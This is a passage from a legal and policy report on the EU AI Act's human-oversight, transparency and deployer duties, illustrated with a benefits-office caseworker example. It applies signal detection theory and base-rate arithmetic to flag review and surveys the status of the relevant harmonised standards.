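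Besides the lasting knowledge in a mental model, overseers need *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. The caseworker may have an excellent model of the software but not know that the vendor updated it last night, or she may see that today's pile of flags is unusually high but not know the system well enough to say why. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which proposes an automatic monitor for unfair outputs, describes a scale of awareness that runs from realising that an output needs checking to being able to predict, after some experience, which cases the system will get wrong.

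### Which kind each ability needs

Ability (a) calls mainly for behavioural understanding, but the sketch of inputs and steps helps the caseworker with failures that nobody has recorded yet.

Ability (b) is largely knowledge about herself, though facts about the system help make it concrete. "Do not rely on the system too much" is hard to act on, but if she knows that half the flags on handwritten letters are wrong, she knows where to slow down.

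For ability (c), she has to know how often claims like hers with this score have turned out to be improper. An explanation that lists the factors behind the score shows a little of how the system produced it. It is useful if it points to something she can check, such as a date in the file, but much less useful if it names a statistical pattern she cannot verify. Gaube and colleagues, reviewing the research, warn that explanations do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

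Deciding to override under ability (d) depends heavily on the case. The best reason to reject a flag is often a fact the software did not have, such as something the claimant explained by phone. Ability (e) requires knowing how stopping the system will affect the office, which an engineer who understands the neural network in detail may not know. For example, half-processed claims might return to the ordinary queue or stay frozen.

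For the five abilities, the caseworker mostly needs behavioural understanding, together with a rough sketch of the system's steps and good knowledge of the case and the office. Behavioural understanding is still less reliable for new kinds of failure, for instance when a new illness appears or the office changes its forms, and the sketch will help the caseworker catch only some of these. For the others, the caseworker needs to recognise that a case is unlike those in the record and pass it to someone who can investigate. That person may well need to know the mechanism.

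### Deciding when to step in

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's task as detecting errors. They analyse it with signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide whether a faint signal, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen, is really there. Here the signal is a mistake by the system. When the caseworker overturns a wrong flag, that is a *hit*, and when she lets it stand, that is a *miss*. Overturning a correct flag is a *false alarm*, and letting it stand is a *correct rejection*.

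The theory separates two things that a count of overrides mixes up. The first is how well the person can tell errors from correct outputs. Langer and colleagues call this sensitivity, but "discernment" is clearer here because "sensitivity" also describes how many improper claims a system catches. The second is the threshold, which is how much evidence of an error she wants before she acts. Rewards and penalties shift this threshold. The textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* points out that someone who earns money for every signal reported and loses nothing for mistakes should report signals all the time. Similarly, a caseworker who has to write a report for each override will probably want more evidence before she overturns anything.

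Discernment has a standard measure, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Someone who overturns 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Guessing gives a d′ of zero, however many flags the person overturns.

Suppose a warning about automation bias makes the first caseworker more suspicious but teaches her nothing about the system. Her d′ stays at 2.1 while her threshold for stepping in falls. If she catches 90 per cent of the wrong flags, the formula implies she also overturns 20 per cent of the right ones. The warning can change how often she steps in, but she needs to know more about the system or the case to step in more accurately. This is a reason to doubt that a warning alone satisfies Article 14, even where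 it changes behaviour.

Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard for what counts as unfair. Without one, nobody can say whether the overseer failed to detect unfairness when they let the shortlist of four men and three women pass.

### One system in two offices

The same arithmetic shows why a provider cannot fully explain a flag without knowing where the customer will use the system. For example, software that flags improper benefit claims might have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 improper claims and 5 of every 100 proper ones. Two offices buy it, and each handles 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are improper in the first office and 10 per cent in the second.

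| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 200 | 1,000 |
| Proper claims | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Right flags (90% of improper claims) | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong flags (5% of proper claims) | 490 | 450 |
| All flags | 670 | 1,350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 67% |

Almost three in four flags are wrong in the first office, compared with one in three in the second. Both offices use the same software and may have the same manual, which correctly states that the system is 90 per cent sensitive and 95 per cent specific. A caseworker who takes this to mean that a flag is about 90 per cent certain is mistaken in both offices, but far more so in the first. To interpret a flag correctly, she needs to know how common improper claims are in her own office.

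In the first office, the caseworker with a d′ of 2.1 would overturn 80 per cent of the wrong flags (392 of 490) and 10 per cent of the right ones (18 of 180), or 410 in all. Of the 260 flags left standing, 162 would be right. The share of right flags would rise from 27 to 62 per cent, and the number of proper claims facing refusal would fall from 490 to 98. If she overturned 410 flags at random, only about 70 of the remaining 260 would be right, still 27 per cent. Her override rate would be the same in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at that rate could not tell whether she was picking out the wrong flags or overturning flags at random.

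The office now misses the 18 improper claims she cleared by mistake as well as the 20 that the software never flagged, so it catches 81 per cent of improper claims instead of 90. She could not have caught those 20, because no one showed them to her. Her mistakes also may not be independent of the software's. If both rely on the same scanned letter, a smudge on it may mislead them both.

How suspicious she should be depends on the office. Suppose she lowers her threshold as described above, so that she overturns 90 per cent of the wrong flags and 20 per cent of the right ones. In the first office, this spares another 49 proper claims and lets another 18 improper ones through. In the second, it spares another 45 proper claims and lets another 90 improper ones through. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to refuse a sick person than to pay someone who is not entitled,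 and she cannot get the answer to that from the software or the arithmetic. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that users of such aids shift their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but by less than would be best.

The provider's choice of threshold also matters. Designers usually set an automatic detector's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the detector on its own. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the detector and the person as one system and finds that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. Software that flags more claims gives a discerning caseworker a chance to catch improper ones she would otherwise never see, but it also gives her more to read, and a tired caseworker may let the extra wrong flags stand.

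An office that does not know what share of its claims are improper might try to work it out from the number of flags. With this software, the share of claims flagged is 5 per cent plus 0.85 times the share that are improper. The first office sees flags on 6.7 per cent of claims, which gives the correct answer of 2 per cent. If an update lowers the specificity from 95 to 92 per cent, the office gets 964 flags instead of 670. The formula then gives a share of 5.5 per cent, which would mean that about half the flags are right. But the share of improper claims is still 2 per cent, and fewer than one flag in five is right. To tell whether the software has got worse or improper claims have risen, the office has to check a random sample of claims by hand, including some that the software did not flag.

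## What must providers supply, and what must deployers do with it?

To interpret a flag correctly, the caseworker needs to know how often the system made mistakes in testing, which the software company can tell her, and how common improper claims are among those her office receives, which the office must find out itself. The AI Act divides duties in a similar way. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's operation transparent and to write instructions for use. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to a competent person. Like Article 14, both will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

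### What the provider has to tell the deployer

Under Article 13(1), a system's operation must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency depend on what the provider and deployer need to fulfil their duties under Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes Article 26. A provider therefore does not have to reveal how its model works internally if the deployer can fulfil its duties without that information.

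Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". It is hard to be both concise and complete about a system with many weaknesses, and the article does not specify which should take priority. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents, some of which are always compulsory and others only under certain conditions. The examples in the table are for the benefits software.

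| Item | When required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Always | Flags sickness-benefit claims for review, but not disability pensions |
| Tested and expected accuracy, and what may change it | Always | 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, lower on handwritten letters |
| Circumstances that may lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse | Always | Staff with a long queue treat flags as decisions |
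| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Where applicable | Highlights two dates that do not match |
| Performance for particular people or groups | When appropriate | More wrong flags on claims with foreign doctors' letters |
| Input data, or information about the training and test data | When appropriate | Minimum quality of scans; few rare illnesses in the training data |
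| Information for interpreting the output | Where applicable | What a score of 80 means |
| Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | If any | Retraining every six months |
| Human oversight measures | Always | Caseworker must open the medical file before refusing |
| Hardware, lifetime, maintenance and updates | Always | Monthly update of the list of illnesses |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | Where relevant | How to export a list of overridden flags |

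The instructions must also identify the provider and say how to contact it, which matters if the office has a question.

Several of the items that would help most with a single flag are required only where applicable. If the software cannot explain its output, the provider has nothing to describe under the item on explanation, and the list does not oblige it to add that ability. But the item on interpreting the output seems to apply to almost any system that gives people a score to act on.

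Under the definition in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, a system's *intended purpose* includes the specific context and conditions of use, and it draws on sales material as well as the instructions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if the provider's documents do not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. Vendors of general office software therefore have a commercial reason to state clearly what their product is not for, which would also help a caseworker.

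The provider has to give the accuracy that deployers can expect as well as the accuracy it measured. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough to interpret a flag from the benefits software, but the company can add a table showing what share of flags are right in offices with different shares of improper claims. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, about 15 per cent of flags are right if 1 in 100 claims is improper, 49 per cent if 5 in 100 are, and 82 per cent if 20 in 100 are. The duty to supply information for interpreting the output arguably requires something like this table, which would cost the company almost nothing.

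Figures for particular groups can matter even more. Suppose that one in ten proper claims in the first office includes a letter from a foreign doctor, and that the software wrongly flags 20 per cent of these but only 3.3 per cent of the rest. The overall specificity is still 95 per cent, but claimants with foreign letters, who make up a tenth of the honest claimants, receive 196 of the 490 wrong flags, or 40 per cent. The caseworker cannot infer this from the overall figure. The provider must supply figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and it is hard to think of a more appropriate case than a system that decides whose sick pay to delay.

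Sterz and colleagues criticised Article 14 for not addressing input. The item on input data partly makes up for this omission. For example, if the manual states that the software reads only the first page of a letter, the caseworker knows to look at the second page herself.

### A manual written for an organisation

The preamble to the Act goes further than the article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, an unofficial copy of the passage on transparency, says the design should enable deployers to understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality, and comprehend its strengths and limitations. Because the article requires only enough transparency to interpret and use the output, "how the system works" is better read as support for the rough sketch of steps that helps a caseworker predict new failures than as a requirement for mechanistic understanding.

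According to the recital, the instructions should also include illustrative examples where appropriate, for instance of the system's limitations and of uses that the provider rules out. They should take into account the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers and be in a language those deployers can easily understand. For a caseworker, three anonymised claims that the software wrongly flagged, with the reasons, would probably be more useful than another page of statistics.

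The recital is also meant to help deployers choose the right system. But Article 13 requires the instructions only to "accompany" the system, so an office that wants to compare two products before buying has to ask both vendors for their instructions.

In both the article and the recital, the intended reader is the deployer, which is normally an organisation. A manual can be comprehensible to an office whose IT department employs a statistician, even if the caseworker cannot follow it. Article 14 partly closes this gap by requiring the provider to supply the system in such a way that the overseers themselves can understand it. But no provision requires that the caseworker be given the manual, so her employer has to make sure she gets it.

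### What the deployer has to do with it

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with the instructions. This gives the instructions legal force. If the provider's instructions limit each person to reviewing 40 flags a day, an office that gives its staff 90 each is breaking the law.

The rule gives a provider's lawyers a reason to want a long list of limitations, because every precaution in the manual becomes the customer's responsibility, though its sales staff would prefer a short one. A provider might even require a doctor to check each flag, knowing that few offices could afford it. Paragraph 3 limits this a little by letting the deployer organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The office can decide which doctor checks the flags and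 when, but it probably cannot skip the checks.

The deployer's main duty towards the overseer is in paragraph 2, which requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. For the caseworker, competence might mean knowing the rules on sickness benefit and being able to read a medical certificate, while training would cover this particular software. She has authority if she can clear a flag without asking a manager who is judged on refusals. Support could mean enough time for each file and someone to call when a case looks strange.

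These duties may not cover every misreading. Suppose the caseworker reads a score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance of fraud. The provider is at fault if the manual never explained the score, and the office is at fault if the manual explained it but nobody trained her. But if the manual is clear, the training was good, and she still misreads the score, a claimant could lose a month's income without anyone having obviously broken a rule. The provider enabled her to understand the score, and the office had good reason to think that she did.

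The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, so far as it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. An office that scans letters on an old machine can cause wrong flags that no provider could prevent. The deployer must keep the system logs under its control for at least six months, which would allow someone to work out later how often each person overrode a flag. Where EU privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment, the deployer must use the information from Article 13 for it, so a vague manual weakens the assessment too. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

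### When the instructions are poor

A provider's manual that describes the software as "highly accurate" but gives no figures would breach Article 13, but the Act offers the office no special remedy. The office can ask the provider for the figures, which a careful public body would have put in the contract. It can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide to rights under the Act, any natural or legal person with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can do this. An office is a legal person or part of one, so the right should be open to it as well as to the claimant.

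Monitoring is difficult with such a manual because the office has nothing to compare its results with. It can create its own benchmark by checking a random sample of claims by hand, and it can add precautions the provider did not think of. Departing from the instructions is riskier, even where they seem unwise, because Article 26 requires the office to follow them. However, Article 26(3) preserves the office's other legal duties, so if benefits law requires it to investigate each claim individually, it must still do so regardless of the manual.

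The deployer's duties are stricter when a problem becomes dangerous. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as injuries and physical damage. A pattern of wrong refusals affecting one nationality could well qualify.

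There is also a simpler argument that the office should stop using the system. If the manual explains so little that nobody there can learn what a flag means, nobody there has the necessary competence, so the office cannot lawfully assign anyone to oversee the system. On this reading, Article 26(2) would make poor instructions the customer's problem as well as the vendor's. That may be harsh on a small municipality, but vendors respond to customers sooner than to inspectors, and the rule would give customers a strong reason to reject bad manuals.

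### Explaining the decision to the claimant

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on RGPD's website, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

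A claimant who lost sickness benefit would normally meet these conditions. She might not know that software was involved, but Article 26(11) requires the office to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 86 does not require the office to explain how the software computed its score. A good answer might be that the software flagged the claim because the dates on two documents differed, that a caseworker compared the documents, and that the employer confirmed the later date. A caseworker needs only a behavioural understanding of the software and knowledge of the file to write this. One who clicked "refuse" without checking the file would find it much harder, because she could describe only the flag. The right to an explanation therefore gives an office some reason to make sure that its overseers review claims properly, even if few claimants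 ever use it.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. If these readings are right, "the software found an irregularity" would not be enough, because a claimant cannot contest an irregularity that nobody has identified.

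An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, expresses doubt that the right will have much practical effect. It covers only some high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Steptoe also notes that Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides such a right. However, the GDPR's right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, so where a caseworker makes the final decision, as in the benefits office, Article 86 may be the only one of the two that helps.

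The provider's duties do not fully cover this right. Article 13 ties transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the right is in Article 86, in a different chapter. On a literal reading, a provider can supply enough transparency for the office to use the software properly but not enough for it to explain a refusal to the person concerned. A sensible provider would not rely on this reading, because its customers will receive the requests for explanation.

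The start date of the right is also unclear. Before the delay, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave it as 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation, as Legal 500 describes it, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. On that basis alone, Article 86 already applies. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and those will not apply to Annex III until December 2027. An office could therefore argue that there are legally no high-risk systems yet whose decisions it must explain. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The office's argument is probably stronger, but a court could accept either.

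### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the Act sets a general duty on AI literacy for providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original text required them to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026 they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". As before, they must consider people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system. Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

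The European Union's legislators wrote in the recitals that a strict duty would not suit every type of organisation and added a burden, particularly for smaller companies. They also wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and penalties. The second point is an odd reason to loosen the rule, because organisations that already treat literacy as a priority did not need the rule.

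A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that the Council preferred a purely voluntary model and the Parliament a more prescriptive one. The firm calls the result a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make a proper effort but not to achieve a particular result.

Commentators emphasize different aspects of the same text. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, welcomes the fact that the legislators "pragmatically recalibrated" the article and did not remove it. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, says that companies no longer have to ensure a specific level. Both descriptions are accurate. How much the legislators gave up depends on how strict the old text was, and its words "to their best extent" meant that it never guaranteed a result either.

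The main loss is that the new text no longer sets a sufficient level of literacy as the target. Suppose the benefits office holds a one-hour webinar, and a quiz then shows that half the staff still misread the score. Under the old text, this was evidence that their literacy was not yet sufficient, so the office had to do more if it reasonably could. Under the new text, the office can argue that the webinar supported the development of literacy and that nobody may demand a particular quiz result. An inspector could still reply that the webinar took no account of what the staff already knew.

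The duty is enforceable, though enforcement is light. In October 2026, *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish news article in OKDiario on the Commission's advice, reported that national authorities had been supervising compliance since August and could impose penalties under national law. Authorities should consider how serious a breach is, its nature and whether it was intentional, and they may count an incident linked to poor training or instructions against the organisation. Organisations do not need a particular course or certificate, and internal records of training are enough. The Commission gives the example of a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts, which should tell them about specific risks such as hallucinations, plausible statements that the model has made up.

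### What is left of the stricter duty

The amendment did not weaken Article 26(2), which requires the overseers of a high-risk system to *have* the necessary competence and training. The two articles can be read together in two ways.

On the stricter reading, the new sentence in Article 4 limits only Article 4, since it begins "This obligation". The legislators changed the general duty but not the special one, presumably on purpose. While the amendment was still a proposal, Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* similarly argued that compliance with the Act would still depend on training and literacy.

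On the looser reading, a deployer only has to make a reasonable effort to give its staff the "necessary competence", because it cannot directly observe what they understand. A deployer could argue for this reading if the legislators accepted in July 2026 that nobody can guarantee an individual's level of literacy. Otherwise the same office would only have to make an effort when training a clerk to use a chatbot, but would have to guarantee the result when training a caseworker to oversee a high-risk system.

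The stricter reading is better, and it is less harsh than it sounds because Article 26(2) concerns whom the office assigns. The office does not have to bring any particular employee up to the required level, but it may only put someone who has reached that level in charge of the flags. If the caseworker fails the quiz, the office can train her again or give the task to a colleague. Employers already treat forklift licences this way. The rule is harder to apply to overseers because the Act does not provide a test for them, as there is for a forklift licence.

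### What official guidance adds

In its *AI literacy questions and answers* from May 2025, before the amendment, the European Commission wrote that the most likely shortcut, relying on the instructions for use or asking staff to read them, might be ineffective and insufficient in many cases. It added that organisations with high-risk systems might need further measures so that employees know how to deal with those systems. The Commission also keeps a collection of more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies, but warns that copying them does not create a presumption of compliance.

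The most detailed advice on overseers is a non-binding guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. The guide grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies work on compliance with the authorities' help. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the amending regulation, and AESIA plans to update it as European standards develop. Its two running examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much aid to grant to families, which is similar to the benefits office case.

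AESIA expects the provider to present information differently to each group that deals with the system. In the aid example, the officials who grant the money learn in ordinary language how accurately the system has predicted social exclusion and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians get the same information in technical terms. Families learn why they received a certain amount, or under what conditions the office would have accepted their application. For families, AESIA asks for more than Article 86 requires, because it calls for counterfactual explanations and expects the system itself to produce them.

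AESIA recommends that training plans cover how the developers met each of the Act's requirements, how to use the monitoring screens, and how the organisation manages risk. It also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed the training, and in the insulin-pump example it pays special attention to new versions of the data or the model. This evaluation is stricter than the new Article 4 requires, but it fits Article 26 well, since an office cannot know who is competent without assessing them. The training plan is less convincing for the caseworker, because it covers the Act's requirements at length and may not cover handwritten letters at all.

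AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, a function the provider builds to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live and again during training. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. In the aid example, the proposed amount does not match the family's income and needs. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because planted errors could cause harm in real use.

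AESIA presents this as a remedy for automation bias, but it can also measure discernment. If 20 of the 100 flags the caseworker sees are planted errors, and she overturns 16 of those and 8 of the 80 correct flags, her rates are 80 and 10 per cent, which gives the d′ of about 2.1 from the earlier example. One weakness is that people look harder when they know they are being tested. The test also covers only the kinds of error the provider thought to plant, which are unlikely to include failures nobody has noticed yet.

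Some of AESIA's advice goes beyond what Article 14 requires. The agency usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, and is wary of arrangements in which people only review actions afterwards. Baum and Laux's warning about approvals given without thought applies to this advice. The measures AESIA lists for understanding a system are nearly all behavioural, such as plain language, counterfactuals and accuracy figures, although its statement that people must understand how a system works to monitor it sounds like a call for mechanistic understanding.

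Under the guide, the deployer should identify which of the Act's requirements arise from its own process and run acceptance tests to confirm that the system meets them. Doing so would catch a vague manual before the office starts to rely on it. The Act does not require this, and a small office may have no one who could run the tests.

AESIA lists 32 documents that an organisation could prepare: twenty for the provider, eleven for the deployer and one for both. They include manuals for the monitoring screens and the forced-error mode, and a description of how much autonomy the office gives the system. None of them covers how the staff did in the evaluation or the forced-error test, so an office could prepare every document without recording whether any caseworker understood the software.

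Other national guidance is mostly about literacy in general. A timeline by the compliance vendor SAIG lists two guides from the Dutch data protection authority, published in March and October 2025. The second sets out four steps: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. The steps would suit an office starting from nothing, and the last again suggests checking results. In Germany, AI Campus offers free courses on the basics of AI and on the Act. These would give a caseworker useful background, but they cannot cover what a score of 80 means in her office.

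More specific help should come from the Commission's promised guidelines on the high-risk obligations, which were still to follow in May according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The amended Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to support AI literacy. It requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations with common objectives. Companies designing software for December 2027 have to decide on their screens and manuals well before then, so many will look to the technical standards, even in draft, for the detail that the guidelines do not yet supply.

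## Which standards deal with human oversight, and what legal weight do they have?

A provider that follows official guidance must still prove that its product meets Article 14 of the AI Act. Following a *harmonised standard*, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can remove much of that burden. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*).

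Suppose an inspector thinks that the caseworker's screen explains too little. The software company would normally have to show that the screen lets the caseworker "properly understand" the system. If the company had followed a cited standard on human oversight, the inspector would instead have to show that the screen departs from the standard, or that the system breaches Article 14 despite following it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes companies that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This is slightly overstated, because an inspector can rebut the presumption of compliance. Standards are voluntary, but a small vendor has little reason to take on the extra work of doing without one.

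### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The Commission's first request, M/593, dates from May 2023, when the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613 to match the final text, and gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August to deliver standards in ten areas.

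Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups. A finished draft goes out for *public enquiry*, during which anyone can send comments and the national bodies vote. The experts then revise the draft in light of the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again. CEN and CENELEC publish the approved standard. The Commission then assesses whether it covers the intended legal requirements and, if so, cites it. Until it is cited, the standard has no legal effect under the Act.

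Every harmonised standard for the Act must include an annex, Annex Z, that links its clauses to the articles they cover and lists what they leave out. Providers can use it to work out how far the presumption of conformity extends. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be listed as covering any article. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

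### What the Commission requested on human oversight

The second request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), deals with human oversight in two sentences. It requires the standards to set specifications for human oversight that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14.

An early version of the first request, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), was more specific. It called for measures that would enable users to "understand, monitor, interpret, assess and intervene in" the relevant aspects of a system's operation, and for standards that defined, where justified, oversight measures for particular kinds of system. The general part of the 2025 request still refers to the passage on human oversight for "specific requirements for vertical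 specifications", meaning rules for one sector or use, but that passage no longer contains any. The reference looks like a drafting leftover. Without such requirements, CEN and CENELEC may write oversight rules for benefits offices or operating theatres but don't have to. They only have to offer a range of solutions from which each provider can choose, which doesn't resolve Raposo's worry that one text cannot serve such different sectors.

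The request's general requirements affect oversight more than those two sentences do. Where applicable, a standard must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for testing compliance. For a clause about understanding, a repeatable test might be to show the screen to twenty caseworkers and count how many can explain what a score of 80 means. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research, so a provider will probably not have to supply experimental methods for looking inside a neural network.

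The European Commission will judge the finished standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and two of the criteria make it hard to write a good standard on oversight. One is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Oversight, however, requires the person using the system, such as a caseworker, to understand it. A standard can require the software to display how often similar flags were wrong, but it can hardly require the caseworker to understand that figure.

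The other criterion is that a standard should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. Any precise statement of how much understanding is "proper" interprets Article 14, while a vague one more or less repeats it. The easiest solution for the drafters is to have each provider decide what its overseers need to know and record its reasons. That would be simple to audit, but the provider would still decide how much understanding is proper, as it already does under Article 14.

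### The first standard to arrive

EN 18286 was the first standard to go from request to citation. It describes a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to organise and check its work and correct mistakes. The public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national members supported the draft, and that those members represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the disputed answers.

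The revised text passed in June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October as the date from which it applied. The October 2026 date in the European Parliament's briefing therefore refers to the citation.

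EN 18286 changes very little for the caseworker. Its citation supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Article 14, on human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions human oversight among the matters the standard addresses, but in the October 2025 draft it appears in a list of legal requirements for which the provider must have a compliance strategy. The provider may meet each requirement through cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules from the Commission itself), other standards or its own solution. A company could therefore run an exemplary quality system and still sell the benefits office a confusing screen, as long as it had documented how it arrived at the design.

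The draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils its requirements. For risks to fundamental rights, the notes to this definition list testing under real-world conditions as one way to find out whether a risk control is effective. Human oversight is a risk control, so the notes support trying out the review screen with real caseworkers before the sale, though they don't require it.

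### The standards still missing

According to the European Parliament, the other standards were still in development in October 2026, so no provider can yet rely on a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The table shows the stage the main drafts had reached in February 2026, according to ETUC, and the articles their subjects correspond to.

| Draft | Subject | Article | Stage in February 2026 |
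|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
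| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Part of 12 | In public enquiry until 10 February |

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation, including the failed vote. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry had not begun by early December 2026 would gain legal effect only after the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III uses. To speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The second request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it if drafts are still outstanding then.

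If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41, and these carry the same presumption. It may do so when it expects no citation within a reasonable time and, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or their standards neglect fundamental rights. The deadline seems to have been missed, but the Commission can argue that citations are on their way. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It might fill the gap with guidance instead, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

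The reluctance is understandable, because officials writing a specification on oversight would face the same difficulties as the committee and would have less technical experience. But guidance, unlike a common specification, creates no presumption of conformity.

### What the international standards ask for

Many companies work with international standards, most of which come from ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. The closest to Article 14 by title is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. It became a full draft in November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German catalogue entry, lists 16 February 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. ETUC summarises the draft as guidance on human control and monitoring. A guidance document contains recommendations, not requirements, so a vendor cannot really breach it. An office that wants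 to cite it in a contract should check whether a final edition has replaced the draft, and should write the recommendations it cares about into the contract as duties.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, deals with controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take over from an automated system. It covers how to observe the system's state, how to hand over control, what resources the handover takes, and how to respond to uncertain events during it. This is mostly relevant to abilities (d) and (e) in Article 14(4), overriding and stopping. Observing the system's state also matters for understanding, since a caseworker who switches the software off needs to see what happened to the half-processed claims.

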